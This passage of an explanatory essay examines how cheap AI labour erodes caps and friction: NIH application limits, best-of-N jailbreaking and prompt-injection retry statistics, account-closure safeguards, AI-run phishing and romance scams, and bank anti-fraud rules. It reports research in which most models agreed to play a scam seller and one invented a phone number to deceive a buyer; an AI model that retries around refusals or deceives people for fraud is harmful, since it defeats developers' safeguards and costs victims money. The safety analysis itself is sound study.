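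People are much scarcer than accounts, so a cap per person should hold better. The strongest recent example is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In July 2025, it announced that, starting with the September 25 deadline, it would accept no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project (NIH, 2025). NIH said it set the limit because AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its review process. It also said in the notice that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed.

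New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count toward the NIH limit. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), a university summary of the rules, explains that a project with several principal investigators counts against each of them, so adding a second one does not let a group submit more applications. But NIH does not limit how often a researcher may appear in other roles, such as co-investigator, so a group can submit more by having different people lead the applications.

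UC Davis' *NIH Update* advises researchers near the application limit to consider carefully whom they list as principal investigator. This may be ordinary planning, but a group could submit 40 applications the same way if seven people were willing to lead them. Finding seven such people is much harder than opening seven accounts, because each leader takes full responsibility for their projects and gives up part of their own allowance.

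The cap prevents one investigator from submitting another batch of 40 applications, but the total number of applications has still risen. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round. By early September, more than 35,000 were already under review for the January 2027 round, with the small-business deadlines still to come. NIH kept emergency measures under which most review committees discuss only 30–35% of applications, instead of about half.

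The total number of applications can rise even when the cap holds, because the cap removes few applications. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Suppose 1,000 researchers submit 1,700 applications, including 13 researchers who submit nine each. A limit of six removes 39 applications, or about 2%. If 400 of the other researchers then use AI to write one extra application each, the total rises to 2,061 without anyone exceeding the limit. If all 1,000 submitted six, the total would be 6,000.

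It's also unclear how much of the increase came from AI. NIH gave no cause in its September notice, and several others are possible. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by an NIH reviewer, says overall success rates fell from about 20% in recent years to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, and describes a "barrage" of well-scored proposals coming back after NIH declined to fund them. *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a news item from the American nursing organisation AONL, attributes part of the fall in early-career researchers' success to more people applying, which a cap per person does not prevent. The January 2027 round also began a new quota year, so researchers who had used up their six applications could apply again.

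Changes at NIH complicate comparisons with earlier years. Jacobson (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, reports that a 43-day government shutdown disrupted all three rounds of 2026, and that NIH had moved all its reviewing into one centre that previously handled 77% of applications. Comparing the May record with older counts from that centre alone would make the rise look far too large. Jacobson's figures imply that an average round across all of NIH used to have roughly 29,000 to 32,000 applications, so the May record was perhaps 5–16% higher. The number might have been higher still without the cap, but we can't tell from these totals.

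### Who pays for a strict limit

A limit can shut out legitimate users. If 100 wrong guesses disable a password, anyone who knows the username can make them on purpose and force the owner through account recovery. NIST lets services take extra steps to make this less likely. Limits per internet address can also block people who have made no earlier attempts. If a university's 5,000 students share one address and a website allows 100 visits an hour from it, then once 100 students have visited in an hour, the website blocks the next one as it would a bot.

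Quotas restrict people with good reasons to try often the most. Since NIH counts resubmissions, a researcher with three excellent proposals that went unfunded for lack of money uses half the year's allowance by resubmitting them. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, points out that when a supervisor reaches the limit, students who work with them may also be unable to submit, even if they have submitted very little themselves.

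One remedy is to charge each author less for a joint paper, but this invites people to add names. Suppose every author has a budget of two, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them 1/a. Someone who adds four names that contributed nothing can submit ten papers instead of two. Shah proposes a cost that falls more slowly:

f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞)/Hₐ, where Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a

N₁ is the number of papers a solo author may submit, and N∞ is the most that someone with unlimited coauthors may submit. If N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20, a five-author paper counts as about 0.49 of a solo paper for each author, so each can submit four such papers.

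The formula comes from a model of academic credit in which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors receives 1/Hₐ of the credit, or about 0.44 with five authors. Under the 1/a rule, an author who added four names would receive 4.4 units of credit from ten papers, compared with two units from two solo papers. Under Shah's rule, the same author would receive only 1.75 units from four papers, less than from the two solo papers. The argument depends on authors caring about their share of the credit. Somebody who mainly wanted one paper accepted, or a grant funded, might willingly share the credit in return for more attempts.

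### A cap on number leaves length alone

If a council limits each resident to one housing objection, the number it receives may stay at forty. But if residents use AI to write longer objections that each take an hour to check instead of 20 minutes, the council's work grows from just over 13 hours to 40 hours, even though every resident has complied with the limit.

NIH's emergency measures save time in committee meetings and in writing summaries, but three assigned reviewers still have to write a critique of every application. Submissions could still become denser under a page limit, and a page that cites twelve planning precedents takes much longer to check than one that cites two.

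## Do AI models' refusals survive endless retries?

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer. But a language model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time and picks each token partly at random, so it may refuse a request one time and answer it another. Each request therefore has some chance *p* of getting through on a single try.

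Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request that it should refuse. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker tries *N* variations of the same request and keeps any that succeed. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of test requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Both models are now old, but retrying raises the chance of success against any model that sometimes fails to refuse.

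At a minute per attempt, a person would need more than four working weeks to make 10,000 attempts. Software could make them for $240 if each attempt sent the model 500 tokens and the model wrote 500 back. This assumes the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes.

### When some requests are harder than others

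The retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, uses a single value of *p*, but a model might answer a mildly harmful question one time in 20 and a question about nerve agents one time in a million. The share of requests it still refuses after *N* tries is then the average of (1 − p)^N across all requests, which can be much higher than (1 − p)^N calculated from the average *p*.

To calculate this share, we need to know how *p* varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

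p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have a *p* very close to zero.

Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent of (1 − p), from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The result has the same form as before, so the average has an exact solution:

share still refused = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, the share is approximately

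[Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The refused share follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of tries divides it by the same factor. If all requests had the same *p*, the share would fall much faster, because each additional try would divide it by the same factor.

With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average *p* is 1%.

| Tries per request | Success if every *p* is 1% | Success if *p* follows Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
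|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 78% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 93% |

A test with one try per request couldn't distinguish these two models. In the Beta case, about 8% of requests have a *p* below one in 10,000, and they make up most of the requests still refused after 10,000 tries. Going from 10,000 tries to a million would cut the share of requests still refused from 7% to 0.7%.

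A request that has failed many times is probably a hard one, because the easy requests get through early. After *N* failures, the average chance that the next try succeeds is α/(α + β + N). It starts at 1%, falls to one in 300 after 100 failures, and to about one in 20,000 after 10,000. At 2.4 cents a try, the first attempt is worth making if the answer is worth more than $2.40, but the 10,001st only if the answer is worth more than about $480. Even an attacker who never gets bored should therefore give up on some requests, though one who would be happy with any of several answers can move on to an easier request.

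### Does the power law hold?

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack on two models. They fitted the Beta distribution to 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the retry formula, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method predicts that a request that failed all 100 times will never succeed, but if its *p* is one in 500, it has an 86% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries.

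They also found that the best attack on one try isn't always the best over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack began behind another but overtook it by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

The chance that any single request is still unanswered falls exponentially with repeated tries, but the average across requests can follow a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that this happens if and only if there are enough requests with *p* near zero, in the right proportions. This explained why one small model, Llama 3 8B, had not followed the pattern in earlier tests. Every request got through within the permitted number of tries, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

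In 2026, researchers disagreed about what happens at large *N*. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that the refused share falls in proportion to

N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where ν sets the speed of the power law and e^(−μ) is the highest chance of refusal that any request can have. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request gets through one time in 1,000, μ is about 0.001, and the exponential term takes over after a few thousand tries. In their experiments, strong attacks produced this faster decline in a small Llama model but not in a more capable OpenAI model.

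Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential decline may come from using too few test requests. Any finite test has a hardest request, and once the others have got through, the curve depends only on that one. A larger test would probably include harder requests and delay the exponential decline. Biroli also found no stable power law before the decline became exponential. The exponent, which would be constant under a power law, rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred.

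Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which nearly impossible requests are rarer. With data from up to 100 variations per request, the new distribution predicted the share of requests still refused after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one AI model and 2 on another. If Biroli is right, forecasts that assume a fixed power law make refusals look more durable than they are. But the study tested only small, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Biroli lacked the computing power to test leading models, and their providers' terms of service prohibit such tests.

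Errors in judging the answers may matter as much as the choice of curve. Researchers usually use another AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Biroli ran two judges on the same answers, and one flagged 4.4% as harmful while the other flagged 0.3%. When people checked the flags, only 14% of the first judge's and 79% of the second's were correct. These mistakes add up over retries, so if a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, a model that always refuses will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by reviewing every flagged answer by hand.

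### Repeats and different attempts

Retrying a request helps an attacker much less if the tries are all nearly the same. Suppose one in 50 versions of a request gets through half the time and the rest never do, so the average chance per try is 1%. An attacker who tries 100 different versions has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, but one who picks a single version at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 2% chance, because most versions never work.

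Hughes and colleagues saw a similar difference in practice. On the three models they compared, varied attempts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeats of the original wording after 500 tries per request. When they sent a successful attempt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Biroli found that repeating a single variation helps at first but then brings diminishing returns.

Blocking exact repeats does little to stop attackers, who have to vary their attempts anyway. Coming up with a new approach after each failure used to take a person's time and imagination, but AI models can now do much of this work.

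### What developers report

An attack's success rate on a single try is a poor guide to how a model will hold up against a persistent attacker, so some developers also report results for repeated attempts. Many of these figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. Resisting prompt injection is a different problem from refusing the user's own request, but retries matter in the same way.

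In a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the success rate within 100 attempts would have been about 99%. The lower actual rate suggests that some targets were much harder than others.

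The success rate also depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the safety and capability report a developer publishes with a model). When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without the extra safeguards.

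Later models resisted repeated attacks better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate within 15 attempts in another Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

Companies are hard to compare on this measure. A VentureBeat comparison from around the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026 found that Anthropic reported how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks. So Anthropic's higher figures for 100 or 200 attempts aren't evidence that its models were less secure.

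Even thousands of failures don't prove that an attack is impossible. After about 6,000 public attempts against an AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, still advised against using such systems where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would be consistent with a chance of success per attempt, *p*, of up to about 0.05%. At that rate, at least one of another 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Willison's own worry was that somebody might try a more sophisticated approach, and the earlier failures don't measure *p* for that approach.

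### Safeguards that lower the chance per try

Training a model to refuse lowers *p*, and so do the safety instructions a company adds to its own chatbot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives single-try results for harmful requests in seven languages. Without added instructions, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's answers were harmless, compared with 99.53% on claude.ai, which adds them. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failed answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

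A newer model isn't always better at refusing. Without the added instructions, the earlier Fable 5 scored 96.94%, meaning about 3% of its answers were harmful, compared with about 5% for the newer model.

These tests left out the safeguards that protect the model in ordinary use. One is a classifier, a separate system that checks requests, answers or both and blocks those that look dangerous. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens conversations in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second language model then checks the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether they are blocked.

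A second layer can greatly lower *p*. If a model fails to refuse 5% of the time and a classifier misses 1% of those failures, *p* falls to 0.05%. At 2.4 cents a try, the average cost of a success rises from 48 cents to $48. But an attacker who will pay that much still gets through, and the gain is smaller if attempts that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier.

Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours and did not get a complete, working attack on known software flaws from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce such an attack, but a less capable AI model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic describes its safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get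 around.

Developers can also respond once they learn that a technique works. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, in more than 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted US export controls on the models. This lowers *p* for a known technique, but not necessarily for the next one, and it is not a hard limit because a few attempts still get through.

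On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Attackers may still get an answer, but only from the older model. This lowers *V*, the value of what they can get by trying.

Stricter safeguards also turn away people with good reasons to ask. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless but sensitive requests without the added instructions and 0.34% on claude.ai. Anthropic accepts that its cyber classifiers block some legitimate security work because it wants a wider margin of safety for a more capable model.

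### Safeguards that limit the number of tries

A company that runs its own model can record attempts and close accounts. A best-of-N attack is conspicuous because it produces so many failures. Suppose each try succeeds with chance *p*, and each failed try leads to the account's closure with chance *d*. The chance of success before closure is

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If each try has a 0.1% chance of getting an answer (*p*) and no chance of getting the account closed (*d*), an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If *d* is 1%, the attacker makes about 91 tries on average before getting an answer or losing the account, and has a 9% chance of getting the answer first. Raising *d* to 10% cuts that chance to 1%, so the attacker would need about 100 accounts for each success. The strength of this limit therefore depends on how hard it is to get new accounts.

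The company can't close an account at the first refusal, because honest users get refusals too. At the 0.34% rate on claude.ai, a nurse who asked 1,000 sensitive but harmless questions would get three or four refusals. If the company waited for 50 refusals, the nurse's account would stay open, but an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt (*p*) would have about a 5% chance of success on each account.

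Monitoring can also happen after the fact. SecurityWeek, a security news site, reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and then reviewed recent usage more widely. It found no evidence that anyone had got around its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. A review like this can lead to an account's closure, but an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer must be banned before the successful try, because a later ban cannot take back an answer already copied.

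Verified access, by contrast, can be a hard limit, provided that applicants can't pass with false credentials and approved users don't share their access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that need Mythos for security or biomedical research can apply through Anthropic's verification programs. This lets Anthropic keep *p* low for the public without refusing every specialist, and an outsider can't get Mythos by sending Fable the same request 10,000 times.

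### Models that anyone can download

None of these limits on *N* works for an open-weight model running on its user's own computer. The developer cannot count attempts or close an account, and the user can leave out any separate classifier. Only the user's time and computing power limit the number of tries. Biroli's study tested two of the models with 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests, or four million attempts per model.

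A downloaded model's refusal training still lowers *p* at first. But the user can also retrain the model to refuse less, and may then need only one try. A hosted model's refusals and account limits therefore protect mainly against uses for which no downloadable model is good enough.

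## What has held back fraud, and does it hold when labour is cheap?

Most scams need somebody to talk to the victim. A scammer who sends a million emails may get thousands of replies, and someone then has to answer each person's questions, reassure them and eventually send payment instructions. This is ordinary conversation, so an AI model doesn't have to be the best available to do it.

### Why scammers said they were from Nigeria

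One well-known email scam offers a share of a West African fortune to anyone who first pays a fee. Scammers kept mentioning Nigeria even though most people recognise the scam at once. Cormac Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that an absurd story helps the scammer, because it puts off people who would otherwise reply and later become suspicious. Emails cost almost nothing to send. As StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) puts the argument, dealing with the people who respond takes the most effort. Someone who chats for a week before becoming suspicious has wasted a week of the scammer's work.

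Suppose a believable email gets 10,000 replies. Of these, 200 come from very trusting people, who each have a 25% chance of paying $2,000, and 9,800 come from doubtful people, who each have a 0.5% chance. An absurd email gets replies only from the 200 trusting people.

| Email | Cost per conversation | Conversations | Expected victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | $40 | 200 | 50 | $92,000 |
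| Believable | $40 | 10,000 | 99 | −$202,000 |
| Absurd | $0.10 | 200 | 50 | $99,980 |
| Believable | $0.10 | 10,000 | 99 | $197,000 |

A doubtful person brings in $10 on average, so a scammer should avoid them when each conversation costs $40. If a conversation costs ten cents, the number of people worth talking to rises from 200 to 10,000. The number of victims only doubles, because the scammer was already reaching the people who were easiest to deceive. The new victims are people whose doubts used to make them unprofitable.

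Herley also explained why some scams barely get started. When potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer can profitably find may fall 1,000-fold. The scammer needs to tell good targets from bad ones, but can only learn how by finding many victims. If conversations are cheap, the scammer can afford to talk to everyone and learn from the results.

AI agents also weaken scambaiting, in which volunteers or programs pose as victims to waste scammers' time. An hour of pointless conversation takes up an hour of a human scammer's time, but an agent can handle it at very little cost to its owner. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) predicts that scammers will automate telling baiters from real victims, and puts more weight on using AI baiters to gather intelligence. If a baiter learns which bank account the scammer uses, the bank can close it, even if the conversation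 cost the scammer almost nothing.

### Messages researched for one person

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Mass phishing sends the same message to everyone. Spear phishing messages are more convincing because they use research on the recipient, but that research used to make them far more expensive.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured how well AI phishing works and how much labour it saves, using models that are now old. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group sent a generic spam email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, and also 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and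 wrote for each person. It was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work. Researching and writing one email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did it for about four cents.

The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, aimed at students and researchers. The study therefore doesn't show that AI matched an expert who tailored every message. Each group also had only about 25 people, so small differences between the click rates mean little.

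Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, a rate they borrowed from legitimate marketing, and that the average payoff is $136. An email with a 54% click rate is then worth about $1.73. Tailoring an email by hand takes 34 minutes, which costs $3.10 at the Russian wage they used for a low-cost scammer, $5.47 an hour, so each email loses money. An AI email costs five cents. They estimated that a scammer would need about 10,000 targets to recover the cost of building the AI tool, or 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks paid off. AI can now do much of the programming too, so the break-even point is probably lower.

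### The people who write romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends someone over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). In one division of about 300 people, 87% followed scripts to find targets and win their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

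The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages that a worker then pasted into the chat. None reported a fully automated scam. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was that trafficked labour still cost less than using AI through an API. AI prices have fallen a lot since then, so this obstacle has probably weakened.

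Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted by text with one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The AI also scored higher for trust.

The comparison favours the AI in some ways. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app. The volunteers had agreed to chat with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, so we can learn little from the study about how many strangers would reply. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly. The researchers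 attributed this to hindsight, but it may also mean that people can spot an AI when they have a reason to look.

Safety filters have trouble detecting romance scams because the messages are friendly and, taken one at a time, harmless. On simulated dialogues, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams but only 2% of romance scams, and all of the romance scam flags were for something innocent.

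### A scam conversation for cents

Newer models will run some scams from start to finish. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study from the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) told ten models to play someone giving away patio furniture online. The seller had to get the buyer to pay a delivery fee of $70, or $35 to begin with, before anything arrived. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

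The three more trusting buyers paid in 87–92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The fourth wanted some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found, and paid in only 21%. Some models got this buyer to pay by making up an identity. One, Kimi K3, invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer and got the money every time.

xAI's Grok 4.7 refused all 120 of its conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. But eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time, so a scammer would not have to look far for a willing one. The 61% is not a forecast of how real people would behave, since the buyers were programs with instructions to want the furniture. The study is better evidence of what the conversation costs and of how many models will take part.

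### What the loss figures can't tell us

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Investment fraud made up $8.6 billion of this, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Many victims never report, so the true total is higher. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites an estimate by the US Federal Trade Commission that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

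Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI, but this is a poor measure of AI's share. Victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written message, so the figure may be far too low. But a complaint can also mention AI when AI made no difference to the outcome. The FBI notes that investment complaints mentioning AI came to only $632 million, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the figure would also be low if most investment scammers hadn't used AI.

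The trend in reported losses doesn't show whether AI has increased fraud either. Losses rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fraud was already growing quickly with human labour, and losses rose by a smaller percentage in 2025.

### Which checks work by tiring the fraudster?

Banks, shops and insurers use several kinds of friction against fraud.

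*Security questions* rely on a secret, such as the name of a first pet, and usually on a limit on wrong answers. They depend on effort more than they seem to, because patience helps an attacker find out the answer even if it doesn't help them guess it. The trafficked workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had to learn each target's family background, hobbies and daily schedule in the first few conversations. An agent can ask thousands of people the same questions.

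*Call-backs* check a request through a channel the fraudster doesn't control. If a company gets an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, an employee can phone the supplier on a number already on file. A fraudster can't answer that phone, so sending more or better emails wouldn't help. The protection disappears if the employee calls a number given in the email. Incoming calls prove little, since AI can make them too. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which automated callers got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates.

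Banks can make the same kind of check with each other. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had flagged that account a month earlier, so the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the money.

*Document checks* only sometimes depend on forgery taking effort. Suppose the airline from earlier refunds hotel costs after a cancelled flight and asks for a receipt. Faking a convincing receipt used to take some skill and perhaps an hour, but an image model can do it in seconds. (AI-made medical certificates raise the same problem in benefit claims.) Most of the protection is gone if the clerk only checks whether the receipt looks genuine, but a better-looking fake makes no difference if the clerk asks the hotel whether the passenger stayed there. That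 call may take ten minutes of staff time, which the airline has to pay for.

*Manual review* of refunds and insurance claims deters fraud partly because follow-up questions tire out people with weak claims. Agents remove most of that effect. Reviewers also catch some false claims, which still deters fraud if the people caught are penalised, but this deterrent weakens when claims grow faster than the number of reviewers. In the earlier example, a one-in-20 chance of a $500 fine was enough to make false claims unprofitable. If claims increase fivefold and the airline hires no more reviewers, it may catch only one false claim in 100. A false claim then costs $5.50 on average, well below the $20 it brings in. Filing a false claim therefore becomes less risky as more people do it.

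*Waiting periods* don't tire out an agent, but they can protect the victim in another way.

### Why a delay can still work against an agent

When a bank holds a payment for a day, the victim may have second thoughts, a relative may ask about it, or another customer may report the receiving account. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that somebody notices the fraud. The chance that nobody notices within 24 hours is then 0.9^24, or about 8%. This is the same retry formula, but here each extra hour gives the defenders another chance to succeed. The fraudster's patience doesn't change the result because the money can't move any sooner.

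An agent can use the delay, though, to message the victim throughout the day, explain why the bank is being difficult and suggest what to tell the clerk. A human scammer could do this too, but only for a few victims at a time. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them didn't know it was a scam. One of the people contacted was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. Victims who don't know they are being scammed may have almost no chance of noticing in any given hour until an outsider steps in, so a delay helps much more when the bank uses it to call the customer.

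Speed also matters after a transfer. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. In one case, homebuyers had wired $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their lawyers, and all of it was still in the receiving account. But these were cases in which freezing looked possible, and the money frozen was only about 3% of all losses reported that year.

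### When UK banks had to refund victims

The UK has tried both delays and refunds for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's and receiver's firms splitting the cost equally. Later that month, firms also gained the power to hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate.

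Refunds give banks a reason to stop scams, but they don't make a scam any more work for the scammer. Splitting the refund equally between the sending and receiving firms matters most for the receiving firm, which previously had little to lose when a scammer opened an account with it.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams was about 21% lower in the policies' first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of all APP losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on fraud prevention, claims handling and other administration, so the measured benefits exceeded the costs.

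It's harder to say how much of the fall the rules caused. They applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which had the most room to improve, but unusually high rates often fall without any new policy. The UK payments regulator's *APP scams performance report* (PSR, 2026) also shows that losses had already fallen 18% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, before the rules began. Some firms may have acted early because they knew the rules were coming. The power to hold payments also began in the same month as the refunds, so the totals don't show how much of the fall each caused.

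Some fraud may have moved to payments that the refund rules don't cover. These include payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, an article from the British consumer organisation Which?, also lists card payments and international transfers. These exclusions are why victims got back only 65% of all APP losses, while the PSR (2026) reports 88%, or £316 million, for claims that qualified.

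The PSR sees no indication that refunds have made customers significantly less cautious. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, though that figure also depends on how strict the firms are. People can also abuse refunds by pretending to be victims, so banks need ways to check claims too.

### Is moving the money the real bottleneck?

Automated conversation may add less fraud than Herley's argument suggests if scammers already find more victims than they can collect money from. Squire notes that a working scam also needs a real listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure among the remaining limits on fraud agents.

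Scammers often receive money through mule accounts, which belong to other people. If a mule account costs $500 and takes five payments before the bank closes it, it adds $100 to the cost of each payment. The patio-furniture scam, which brings in $70, would then lose money even if the conversation were free. For a $2,000 romance scam, the same $100 is only 5% of the takings. If moving money is the bottleneck, AI may mainly help scammers pick richer victims rather than take small sums from many more people.

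Some evidence suggests that accounts scammers can use are scarce. In UK data from before the refund rules, payment firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received fraud at 41 times the big groups' rate by value, according to Plenitude Consulting. This suggests that scammers seek out the firms where an account is easiest to open or keep. The syndicates that Gressel and colleagues studied also had senior staff handle both laundering and the final request for money.

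But the same syndicates put 87% of one division's staff on finding and befriending victims, which they probably wouldn't have done if persuasion had taken no work. Both jobs can limit fraud, and which one matters more depends on the scam. Cryptocurrency also makes it easier to avoid banks. Complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of all losses reported to the FBI.

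An AI agent that can persuade people to pay a stranger can probably also persuade some of them to lend their bank accounts, which may help fraudsters move the money. The account that received the Oregon city's $6 million had received $1.3 million from an elderly homebuyer in Missouri a month earlier. Its owner was another scam victim, whom the fraudsters had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

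## What happens to public services that paperwork used to ration?

Many people who are entitled to a public benefit never claim it, often because claiming is too much trouble. Researchers call the difficulty of dealing with government *administrative burden*. In a 2015 paper, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided it into three kinds of costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what is available and how the rules work. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, collecting documents and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs are the emotional toll of dealing with a bureaucracy again and again.

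AI agents could reduce all three burdens. The table below is based on Schmitz and colleagues, who matched each burden with abilities that would lighten it.

| Cost | What people have to do | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
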